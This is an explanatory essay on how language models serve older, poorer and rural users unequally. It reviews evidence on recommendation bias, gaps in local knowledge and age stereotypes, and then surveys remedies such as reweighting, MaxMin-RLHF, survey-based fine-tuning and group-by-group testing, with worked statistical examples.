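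In Chen and colleagues' restaurant study, models chose from a fixed list, and the restaurants they recommended to the richest users cost more than twice as much as those they recommended to the poorest. Much of this gap could be reasonable if the models were estimating what people could afford. The researchers then gave every user the same budget, high enough to cover most of the restaurants. Eight of the 13 significant differences between groups remained, and the restaurants recommended to the richest users still cost $13.30 more per visit than those recommended to the poorest.

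When users had the same budget, the models suggested restaurants that cost $12.10 more for the oldest users than for the youngest. But the youngest profiles were children, and in the earlier test without a stated budget, most of the age difference in price was between children and adults. Among adults, the models also suggested places closer to the centre of the neighbourhood for older users than for younger ones. That would suit someone who has trouble walking, but it gives a healthy 74-year-old fewer places to discover.

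The shopping study offers a clearer case, because a request for the cheapest flight leaves little to infer. A model that recommends a more expensive flight because of the user's bank balance is following its guess about her instead of her instruction. Setting a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, probably because a number is less open to interpretation than the word "cheap".

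### What models know about places

Thin training data is a more plausible cause when models are less accurate about certain places. Chen and colleagues used the same 320 user profiles in every neighbourhood, so labels about the user can't explain the differences between neighbourhoods. The models invented restaurants at a higher rate in places with fewer visitors and reviews, and this higher rate nearly disappeared once they had a list of real ones. Both results are what one would expect if the models lacked the information.

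Live web search significantly reduced the rate of invented restaurants in only two of the five cities, and the neighbourhoods with the most inventions stayed largely the same. One explanation is that the web itself has gaps. If nobody has reviewed a café online, a model will have difficulty learning about it in training or finding it through search.

Missing information explains less about which real restaurants the models overlook. In the open-ended test, the models never mentioned 94.2 per cent of a neighbourhood's restaurants to any user. The share was still above 90 per cent for the two newest models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models chose from a sample of 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood, they still left many out, and they left out a larger share in neighbourhoods with fewer online reviews. A restaurant could therefore be overlooked even after someone adds it to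 a database.

The study covered no rural areas, and the evidence about them is older or less specific. In 2023, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT about environmental justice, the unequal burden of pollution and other environmental hazards, in 3,108 US counties. It gave locally specific information for only about 17 per cent of them, mainly populous ones. In rural states such as Idaho, most people lived in a county for which it gave no such information. That version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web and is far behind current models. *LocalBench* tested newer models, but its averages pool rural and urban counties.

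The evidence is stronger for differences between countries. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely documented facts, describes the BLEnD benchmark, on which models did well on questions about everyday life in the United States and much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia. Because the language differs as well as the place, this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from a shortage of text about Ethiopia. The gap may be much smaller for an English-speaking villager in the United States, who doesn't face the language barrier.

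Whether rural people get worse answers also depends on what they ask. A model can learn about blood pressure tablets from medical text written anywhere, because the information is the same in Idaho as in Boston. But it can't reliably answer which local clinic opens on Saturdays unless someone has put the opening hours online.

### How models portray older people

The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI의 미묘한 연령 편향…"노인, 따뜻한데 역량 낮다"*, reports on a study of age stereotypes by Hong Wan, Choi Moon-jung and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology institute. The researchers asked GPT-4o in neutral terms to describe people aged 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and collected 900 texts. They scored the texts on warmth (traits such as kindness and trustworthiness) and competence (ability and efficiency). GPT-4o described people aged 60 and over as warm but less competent than younger people.

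Words for assertiveness also became rarer as the people described got older. GPT-4o tended to divide life into three stages, the last starting at 60, and it described people in their seventies and beyond in rather uniform terms. The researchers note that the mass media also regularly portray older people as kindly but less capable.

Here too, the model was responding to a label, since each prompt stated an age. It most likely learned to associate old age with lower competence from its training text. Younger people may have written much of the web text about being 80. If so, a shortage of older writers would matter even though there is plenty of text about older people. The study can't test this because it examined only the model's output. Its prompts also asked for descriptions, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o gives older users worse help. A model that associates old age with lower competence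 might explain a banking app more slowly and patiently, or it might suggest that the user ask a grandchild for help.

In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 people aged 63 to 91 rated technology advice written by a language model. Those with more schooling were more confident about the solutions and more likely to think they could follow them, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31. Only 27 participants reported their education, and 10 of those had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the result is tentative and offers little evidence about older people who left school early.

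The result suggests that equally good answers may help people unequally. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) also suggests this. Among students who took programming and game theory courses with AI help, university rank and prior knowledge were the most consistent predictors of exam scores. The study attributes the advantage to how the students learned. The models answered easy questions almost perfectly, so poor answers are unlikely to explain much of the gap there. An audit that compares only the answers would miss this kind of disadvantage.

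### A test that favours older authors

Language models increasingly help decide which posts people see online. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested whose posts the models select. They used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, income, education and other traits in a survey. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI repeatedly picked 10 posts out of 100, at first based on the text alone.

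The models favoured authors aged 65 and over most. This group's share of the recommended posts was 3.5 percentage points higher than its share of the posts not recommended, while for authors aged 25 to 34 it was 2.7 points lower. The models were not given the authors' ages, but they more often recommended long, negative and opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. Those topics made up 48.7 per cent of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3 per cent of posts by those aged 18 to 24.

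That preference alone could produce a gap of about this size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people aged 65 and over wrote 20 of the 100 posts, and that 30 per cent of everyone else's posts are about news and social issues. In the study, when the instructions set no particular aim, the share of posts on these topics was 27.6 points higher among the recommended posts than among the rest. A model with that preference, choosing at random within each topic, would take about 23 per cent of its recommendations from older authors, who would have written just under 20 per cent of the remaining posts, a gap of 3.7 points. But topic is probably not the whole explanation, because older authors kept an advantage in all three models after the researchers accounted for topic, length and tone.

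Older people write less of the web's text, yet their posts did better in this study, so a group's writing is not always at a disadvantage when it is scarce in the training data. The result may not apply to older people who write little online, since every author in the study had a Twitter account. Results for income and education were less consistent. Better-educated and higher-income authors generally did better, but the pattern varied between models, and the largest of these gaps disappeared once the researchers accounted for content.

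Once the models were given likes and follower counts, adding each author's age and other traits made little difference to which posts they chose. The instructions mattered much more. The oldest authors' lead rose to 11.5 points when the researchers asked for controversial posts, and became a 1.7-point deficit when they asked for popular ones.

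## Can reweighting or new data correct the skew?

A developer who has too little data from older, poorer or rural people can collect more or give the existing data more weight. Survey statisticians have used the second method, called reweighting, for decades.

### How survey weights work

Each member of a group gets a weight equal to the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample:

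weight = target share / sample share

Suppose a company has 10,000 raters, of whom 200 (2 per cent) are older people, but older people make up 20 per cent of the population it wants to serve. To correct for this, the company gives each older rater a weight of 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 and everyone else a weight of 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82. An older rater's choice then counts about 12 times as much as anyone else's, and older people as a group have 20 per cent of the influence.

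The price is precision. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would produce an equally precise result:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights here add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to 200 × 100 + 9,800 × 0.666, or about 26,530. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 26,530, or about 3,770, which means the company's 10,000 paid raters give the same precision as about 3,770 equally weighted ones.

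After reweighting, the data on older people still comes from 200 raters. If half of them prefer an answer, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, with or without weights. The margin is wider for smaller groups. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 raters are old, poor and rural, but this group makes up 3 per cent of the population. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 30, and one person with unusual tastes shifts the group's result by 10 points.

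### Views that nobody recorded

Weighting also assumes that the people in a sample resemble the members of their group who are missing from it. This assumption is doubtful for older or rural people recruited online. Enock and Margetts ran a British survey through Prolific. Their sample matched the population on age, gender and region, yet nearly everyone in it had used a chatbot.

If the assumption is wrong, weights can make a result worse. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of older people and 40 per cent of everyone else want to keep bank counters, so national support is 46 per cent. Older people who do paid tasks online probably bank online too, so they may be less likely to want the counters. If only 35 per cent of the older raters want to keep them, support among all raters is 0.02 × 35 + 0.98 × 40 = 39.9 per cent without weights and 0.20 × 35 + 0.80 × 40 = 39.0 per cent with them.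 The weights move the result further from 46 per cent because they give more influence to the older raters, who support the counters less than older people in general do.

The company could also weight its raters by how often they go online, as long as some of them rarely do. If it recruits only through websites, it has no such raters, and weighting can't supply their views.

### Changing the mix of pretraining text

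In pretraining, developers can weight sources by choosing how much of the mix comes from each one and how many times the model trains on each page. If local newspapers and farming forums supply 1 per cent of the text, and the model trains on their pages three times and all other pages once, their share rises to 3 / (3 + 99), or 2.9 per cent.

Survey weighting requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and web pages seldom state the author's age, income or location. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, note that pretraining data rarely contains text that explicitly links a group's identity to its opinions. Developers could guess the author's group from the language, but they would then also give extra weight to imitations. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that about half of the texts they recognised as African American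 Language were unlikely to be by native speakers.

The website a text comes from can be a poor guide to whose views it expresses. A county newspaper covers rural life, but journalists write it. Giving it more weight would probably improve a model's answers about the county more than it would change whose views those answers reflect. Repeating one village's page in the training data also adds no information about the next village.

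Developers can also set the weights according to the model's own errors. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites Oren and colleagues (2019) and others, who trained language models to perform well across a range of topics, including the hardest ones, and not just on average. Topics are much easier to label than authors. This approach might improve a model's handling of farming or pensions, but it doesn't account for whether farmers or pensioners wrote the text. The benefit of source mixing for older, low-income or rural people is therefore largely unknown. Repeating a page also has a clear drawback, because it takes the place of another page in a training run of fixed length.

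### Protecting the worst-off group in feedback training

Weights are easier to apply in human feedback training, because a company can ask its raters how old they are. But weights that match the population still leave a minority outvoted. In an earlier example, 60 per cent of people under 65 preferred answer A, which described online banking as progress, and 70 per cent of older people preferred answer B, which defended counter service. The table shows how often each group would get the answer its members prefer, calculated with the same formula and a penalty weight of 0.1.

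| Method | Probability of answer A | Under 65 | Aged 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of raters are older, no weights | 98% | 60% | 31% | 54% |
| Weights raise older raters to 20% | 83% | 57% | 37% | 53% |
| Serve the worst-off group as well as possible | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reweighting improves the result for older people by only six percentage points. Aiming for the best result for the worst-off group helps older people much more, but it lowers the result for younger people by ten points and the overall result by four. The result in the last row would be the same if older people were 5 per cent of the population, because this rule ignores group size. The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal, since the rule doesn't protect any group the developer fails to define.

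Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this rule into a training method. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a technical name for human feedback training.) The method looks for the model that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

lowest average reward among the groups − β × drift from the starting model

One method trains a separate reward model for each group of raters without asking raters their age or income. An algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During language model training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour. Not asking for personal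 details protects raters' privacy, but the resulting groups may not be the ones a developer cares about. Raters might divide into those who like long answers and those who like short ones, with older people in both groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how accurately a single reward model predicts a minority's choices. The model predicted 70.4 per cent of one group's choices correctly when a second group with different preferences was the same size, but only 42 per cent, which is worse than chance, when the second group was ten times as large.

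They also prove that a model trained on a single reward falls short of the best model for any group with distinctive preferences. The minimum shortfall in their proof is proportional to 1 minus the group's share of the feedback. Raising a group's share from 2 to 20 per cent therefore cuts this minimum by only 18 per cent (0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82), although the actual shortfall could shrink by more.

To test the remedy, the researchers trained Tulu 2 7B, an openly available model, for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to 50 prompts before and after training, judging from each group's point of view. With ordinary training and a ten-to-one ratio between the groups, GPT-4 picked the new answers 45 to 46 per cent of the time when judging for the smaller group. With MaxMin-RLHF, it picked them 56 to 60 per cent of the time, and the rate for the larger group was also slightly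 higher.

Much of that gain may come from balanced data. The researchers appear to have trained the MaxMin models on groups of equal size, and ordinary training on equal groups already gave the same group 52 to 54 per cent. The remaining advantage of 2 to 8 points could be chance, since there were only 50 prompts. GPT-4 also simulated every rater, so the experiment involved no older, poorer or rural people.

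The method works best when one answer can satisfy both groups, as in a smaller experiment with film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and one-fifth preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones that suited both groups. It is harder to satisfy both groups when one wants an answer that defends a bank counter and the other wants one that dismisses it, though an answer that set out both views might come close. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, describes MaxMin-RLHF training as unstable and computationally demanding because it has to balance competing aims and train several reward models.

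Ramesh and colleagues' method, group robust preference optimisation, needs no reward models. It builds on direct preference optimisation, in which a model's loss is high when it favours answers that raters rejected. The method aims to minimise the highest average loss among the groups. Each time the model trains on a comparison, the algorithm raises the weight of the group that supplied it, and raises it more if the loss was high. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, so groups whose preferences the model keeps getting wrong gain influence as training goes on.

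In simulations with invented groups, the method worked better than fixed weights based on the amount of data from each group. Fixed weights had no effect when the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn. The researchers then trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

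The model initially did worst for the second and fifth of the five countries, which were Egypt and Japan if the researchers numbered them in the order they listed them. Japan had supplied the most data, so in that case weights based on size would have reduced its influence when it should have been increased. A group can be badly served for reasons other than a shortage of data, so a developer has to measure how well the model does for each group before choosing weights.

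The experiment grouped people by country, so it doesn't show a gain for older, low-income or rural people within a country. It also treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which teaches a model the majority view but not how opinion is divided. The prompt told the model which country to answer for, so a chatbot trained this way for age groups would need the user's age or an estimate of it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to adjust the balance between the two.

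### Training on survey answers

Developers can also train a finished model on opinion survey results. Suh and colleagues collected about 70,000 opinion distributions in a data set called SubPOP, each showing how one group answered one question. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew surveys. Unlike web text, the survey answers can be weighted to match the population.

The model sees a group and a question and gives a probability for each answer. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the group's:

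divergence = sum over the answers of [group's share × ln(group's share / model's share)]

Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question. A model that assigns 90 per cent to the first answer and 10 per cent to the second has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. A model that assigns 50 per cent to each has a divergence of 0.02. The formula heavily penalises a model for giving little weight to an answer that many people chose, so it discourages flattening a group's views into the majority answer.

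Suh and colleagues tested four models on OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's. Guessing every answer option equally often scored 0.178. The models' average distances were between 0.138 and 0.173 before training and between 0.094 and 0.106 afterwards. The researchers reported a reduction of 32 to 46 per cent, though these averages imply no more than 40. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, and its last column shows the distance that would remain from the survey's sampling error alone.

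| Group | Before training | After training | Sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.043 |
| Postgraduate | 0.174 | 0.106 | 0.015 |

Older people gained a lot, even though the training data contained no age groups. But younger people gained more, so the gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 0.010 to 0.019, and people aged 65 and over ended up with the worst match of the four age groups.

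The 22 groups in the training data are modelled on those in Santurkar and colleagues' steering test, which included people with low incomes. Training brought Llama 2 7B 38 to 54 per cent closer to the best achievable result for every group. Suh and colleagues think the gains were this even because they used the same number of training examples for each group, which is a form of reweighting. More data would bring further but diminishing gains. A quarter of the training data produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that a data set 25 times as large would reduce the distance for Mistral 7B from 0.096 to about 0.07.

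Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, give a rare figure for rural residence. They trained models on answers to the European Social Survey, then changed one trait in a simulated respondent's profile and compared the resulting change in answers with the difference between real groups. The table gives the average error in points on the survey's answer scale.

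| Change in the profile | Without survey training | With survey training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high education | 0.261 | 0.149 | 43% |
| Aged 18–29 to aged 60 and over | 0.399 | 0.216 | 46% |
| Urban to rural | 0.123 | 0.111 | 10% |

The rural gain is small, partly because the initial error was small. These questions concern personal values, and the gap might be wider on fuel taxes or hospital closures.

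Huang and colleagues were mainly trying to fix a different fault. A model trained on one question at a time can get the right share of satisfied people and the right share of happy people but get the overlap between the two groups wrong. They trained one model to predict the totals for each question and another to fill in whole questionnaires. They then weighted the completed questionnaires until their totals matched the predicted ones, using a procedure survey statisticians have known since 1940. This reproduced the links between answers much better than question-by-question training did.

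Training a model on survey answers doesn't always preserve their variety. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a version of the model Tulu 3 trained on World Values Survey answers gave the same answer every time to one question that divided real people. So did GPT-4o. Both still matched 79 per cent of people's answers to it, the best result of the six models compared, presumably because 79 per cent of people had picked that answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after training four small models on three surveys. The training method may explain the disagreement. The Tulu model had been through direct preference optimisation, which can push nearly all the probability onto one answer, while the small models learned to predict individual people's answers, which rewards matching the whole distribution.

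Researchers who want to avoid using personal records can instead adjust simulated respondents to match published totals. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that this corrects the totals but leaves people's opinions on different issues too strongly correlated. Before adjustment, simulated Americans' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, as if everyone followed a party line. After adjustment to the national totals on one survey, they were still 1.54 times as strongly correlated in one test and 2.43 times in another. Bang and colleagues brought the simulated opinions closer to real people's by also giving each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some disagreements with their party, all drawn at random.

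*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that also avoids interviews and individual records, and that runs on a laptop. On unseen questions from surveys of a kind it had trained on, about 4.5 per cent of its answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model based on demographic traits. On new questions, the figure was 4.7 per cent, and two systems that relied on a commercial provider's models did better, at 3.7 and 3.3 per cent. A cheap and private method may therefore be least accurate on new questions.

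All these methods improve a model's predictions when the prompt describes a group or a person. A developer would still have to decide how a chatbot should use that knowledge when a pensioner says nothing about herself.

### Recruiting the people who are missing

Recruiting more people from an under-represented group improves precision quickly. Suppose the company with 200 older raters recruits 800 more. Older people now make up 1,000 of its 10,800 raters, so their weight falls from 10 to 2.16, and everyone else's rises to 0.88. The pool has grown by only 8 per cent, but by Kish's formula its effective sample size has grown about two and a half times, from about 3,770 to about 9,500. The margin of error for older people shrinks from 7 points to 3.

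The new raters would have to come from outside the usual websites, or they would bring the same views as the first 200. Pollsters such as Pew already recruit people by post and phone. The Taiwan Election and Democratization Study of 2024 reached a national sample of 1,206 people by telephone. An interviewer could read two short chatbot answers aloud to someone who has never used a chatbot and ask which is better. Developers use this kind of comparison in human feedback training.

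Ali and colleagues did not train a model on older people's ratings, so we don't know how much this would improve a chatbot. New raters could still choose only among the answers a model generates.

The cost of collecting new data would be modest for a large developer. One study recruited Americans online and paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a set of surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying 800 people would cost $48,000. Reaching people offline would cost more, because interviewers would have to phone or visit them.

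### Simulations built from long self-reports

Researchers can also simulate individuals from what they say about themselves. Age, schooling and income reveal little about what a particular person thinks, so better use of group labels can improve predictions about individuals only to a limited extent. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), Ku, Liu and colleagues tried to predict answers to 14 questions in the Taiwanese survey. A statistical model given only people's demographic traits got 47.0 per cent right, barely better than the 46.6 per cent it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. A model also given their answers to 28 other questions got 58.3 per cent right.

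The $60 interviews come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study the researchers have since rerun with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave Claude different amounts of this material, withholding the answers it had to predict, and asked it to predict each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions.

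| What the model knew about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent, so demographic traits again added almost nothing. The fuller simulations also reduced flattening, raising the spread of simulated answers from 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread. Training a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent when it was trained on demographic traits alone.

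The gains reached people with less schooling and lower incomes. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. The remaining gaps were no larger than those in how consistently participants repeated their own answers over two weeks, which were 3.5 points between education groups and 3.9 between income groups. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The main comparisons don't cover age or rural residence.

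This sample also included few of the people who are hardest to recruit. Only 2.3 per cent, or about 24 people, had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6 per cent. Each would need a weight of 4.6 for the group to match its share of the population. The education result therefore provides little evidence about the least educated Americans, and none about people who are offline, because everyone took part online.

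A larger set of tests was much less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulated people with the real ones in 19 new studies. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's real answer, so a prediction one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. Predictions from the full records averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 from demographic traits alone and 0.629 for random answers. The full records helped to rank people, raising the correlation with their real answers from 0.145 to 0.197, but this correlation is still weak. Even with the full records, the simulations were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

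The two results differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. Park and colleagues mostly predicted people's social and political attitudes from material about their lives and attitudes, and they estimate that the interviews stated or implied the answers to about half of the questions. Peng and colleagues tested reactions to newer situations, such as the use of hiring algorithms. Park's team also found that self-reports didn't help predict choices in games played for real money. Peng's team tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement, so a better model alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Three members of Park's team have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and another holds shares in it, though the team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

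A shorter interview might do almost as well. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Shorter interviews could make it cheaper to include people who are hard to reach, and less tiring for them. Park and colleagues also warn that training a model on this kind of data can make it worse at other tasks, a risk that doesn't arise when the interview is part of the prompt.

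Privacy is harder to protect in these interviews than in a survey. The researchers have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and participants consented only to academic use. A chatbot company would need broader permission, and removing names might not be enough to keep participants anonymous. In a small county, a life story that mentions a farm, a spouse's death and a long illness could identify the person who told it.

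## How should models be tested group by group, and what should count as passing?

A developer who has reweighted old data or collected new data still has to check whether the model improved, and for which groups. A tester can count right answers to factual questions, but someone must first decide what a good answer to a question of opinion is, and researchers disagree about whether a model should mirror public opinion at all.

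### Should a model mirror public opinion?

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values. Training on human feedback usually fits a model to an average preference, which treats disagreement between people as noise. They also cite research suggesting that people deliberate better when they encounter a range of ideas, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If a bank, a council and a local newspaper all consulted one model about closing counters, they would get the same slant.

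Santurkar and colleagues are more cautious, although they built OpinionQA to measure how well models match the public. They call it a probe to help developers and users spot failures, not a target to optimise, because a model that matched a group perfectly would also copy its prejudices. They also warn that models that adopt each user's outlook could deepen polarisation. Sorensen and colleagues accept some of these dangers but think developers should often try to raise scores for how well models match the public.

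Mirroring is clearly wrong when a question has a right answer. If a fifth of the public believed that antibiotics cure colds, a model that mirrored the public would tell one user in five that they do. Sorensen and colleagues treat such questions separately, and count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. The second test is risky for small groups, because a few hundred villagers may be the only people who know that a road floods every spring.

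Mirroring also leaves the advice in a single conversation to chance. In the bus subsidy example, 43 per cent of the country wanted to keep the subsidy. A model that matched that figure would tell 43 users in every 100 that the subsidy should be kept and the other 57 that it should be cut, so a pensioner could get either answer. Mirroring also requires choosing a population to match, a question Sorensen and colleagues raise about products like ChatGPT.

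### Three aims for three kinds of task

Much of the dispute disappears once the task is clear. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable views on a question. (The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A view is reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
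- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a particular view or outlook on request.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a named population does.

The table applies these aims to the closure of a bank counter.

| Task | Suitable aim | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Show the reasonable views | The model explains the case for closing the counter and the case for keeping it |
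| Writing for a user | Adopt a view on request | The model drafts the pensioner's letter of objection |
| Summary of public debate | Show the reasonable views, with the support for each | The model describes the main positions and gives figures from a recent poll |
| Simulated survey | Match the population's spread | If 46 per cent of real customers want the counter, so do 46 per cent of simulated ones |

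Summaries should include figures because a list of views can make a fringe opinion look as common as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that the models of the time struggled to do this. A real poll is therefore a safer source than the model's own estimate.

A good score on a test for one aim is weak evidence that a model meets another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionQA and a similar international collection, GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used tests of distributional match. These tests are relevant to a company that simulates surveys, but they don't show whether a chatbot gives balanced advice.

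Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA to compare base models with versions that had further training. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, Gemma 7B's distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after that training, and the other models also moved away from people's answers. Base models may have looked better than they were because they spread their answers so evenly. Even if further training does make models match people less well, this matters most when the models are used to simulate people. A chatbot that always set out both sides could do badly on this measure and still give good advice.

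It is unclear how much ordinary training already encourages models to show a range of views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports an argument that it does, since long answers tend to include several perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people often prefer assertive answers, which would have the opposite effect. Developers can also train models directly to present a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers.

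To test for range, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, sorting their responses into distinct views and counting as reasonable those above a minimum level of support. If five views on the bank counter qualify, an answer that contains three of them and one other view covers 60 per cent of the reasonable views, and 75 per cent of the views it contains are reasonable.

The minimum can exclude a small group entirely. If older rural people on low incomes are 3 per cent of the population and the minimum is 5 per cent, a view that all of them hold and nobody else shares will not qualify. A tester could instead keep any view that a large share of any named group holds. That would admit more views that most people find unreasonable, so someone would still have to decide which views to exclude.

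AI developers may draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable views in a different place from the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. It found that 31 per cent of practitioners and 4 per cent of the public favoured letting companies train models on copyrighted work without consent. If a view needed at least 5 per cent support to count as reasonable, this one would qualify in a poll of practitioners but not in one of the public. The survey recruited people through university email lists and social media, so the exact figures may not hold more widely.

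### Setting up the test

A tester has to name the population the results are meant to cover, such as adults in Britain or people who claim a state pension. Sen and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the 211 studies they reviewed did not define one. Of those, 45 per cent concluded that models were representative, compared with 22 per cent of studies explicitly about the United States and 11 per cent of studies about the whole world. Part of that difference arises because many of the studies that defined no population tested ways to remove bias, and the reviewers counted a successful method as a positive conclusion.

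The tester then chooses groups and their boundaries. Researchers start old age at 60, 65 or 76, and a model that works well for people in their late sixties may fail people in their eighties. The definition of "low income" should account for household size. "Rural" can mean what a census map shows or what residents say about where they live, which won't always match. The tester should fix these boundaries before seeing any results, because moving one afterwards can make a gap disappear. Readers also need to know what the boundaries are, but Sen and colleagues found that for the average demographic trait, 38 per cent of studies did not list the groups they had divided people into.

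Test questions should come from rural, low-income and older people themselves. Science exam questions don't show whether a chatbot can help a pensioner find out if she qualifies for support with heating bills. Chat logs are a poor source because they leave out people who don't use chatbots. Testers could instead collect questions from libraries, benefits advisers and rural clinics, or by phoning people. Questions about local services need answers that someone has checked locally.

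For opinions, testers should compare the model's answers with a recent, weighted survey that reached people who are offline. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions, not just averages. If half of a group strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, a model that always answers "neutral" matches the group's average but none of its members. For advice, experts can check whether an answer is right, but people from the group can better judge whether they could follow it. Another language model can rate far more answers than people from the group can, but testers should check a sample of its ratings against the group's.

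### How many people are enough?

Small groups need large samples. If a model answers correctly for a share p₁ of one group's questions and p₂ of another's, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that does exist (its power). For accuracies of 75 and 80 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 cases per group. Comparing accuracies of 70 and 80 per cent needs only about 290 cases per group, but comparing 78 and 80 per cent needs about 6,500.

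The formula assumes independent cases, but ten questions from one person are not independent. If 109 people supply ten questions each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,090 cases carry only as much information as about 570 independent ones. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking the same people for more questions.

Groups shrink quickly when testers combine traits. Suppose 20 per cent of a population is older, 20 per cent is rural and 30 per cent is poor, and these traits are independent. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2 per cent of people have all three, or about 120 people in a random sample of 10,000. The table shows how a tester might report results for such a sample, using invented accuracy figures and one question per person.

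| Group | People | Correct answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 8,000 | 80% | ±0.9 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 2,000 | 77% | ±1.8 points |
| Aged 65 and over, rural | 400 | 75% | ±4.2 points |
| Aged 65 and over, rural and poor | 120 | 70% | ±8.2 points |

Accuracy for the last group could be anywhere from about 62 to 78 per cent. The traits often occur together, so the sample would probably include more than 120 such people. Even 240 would leave a margin of error of almost 6 points either way.

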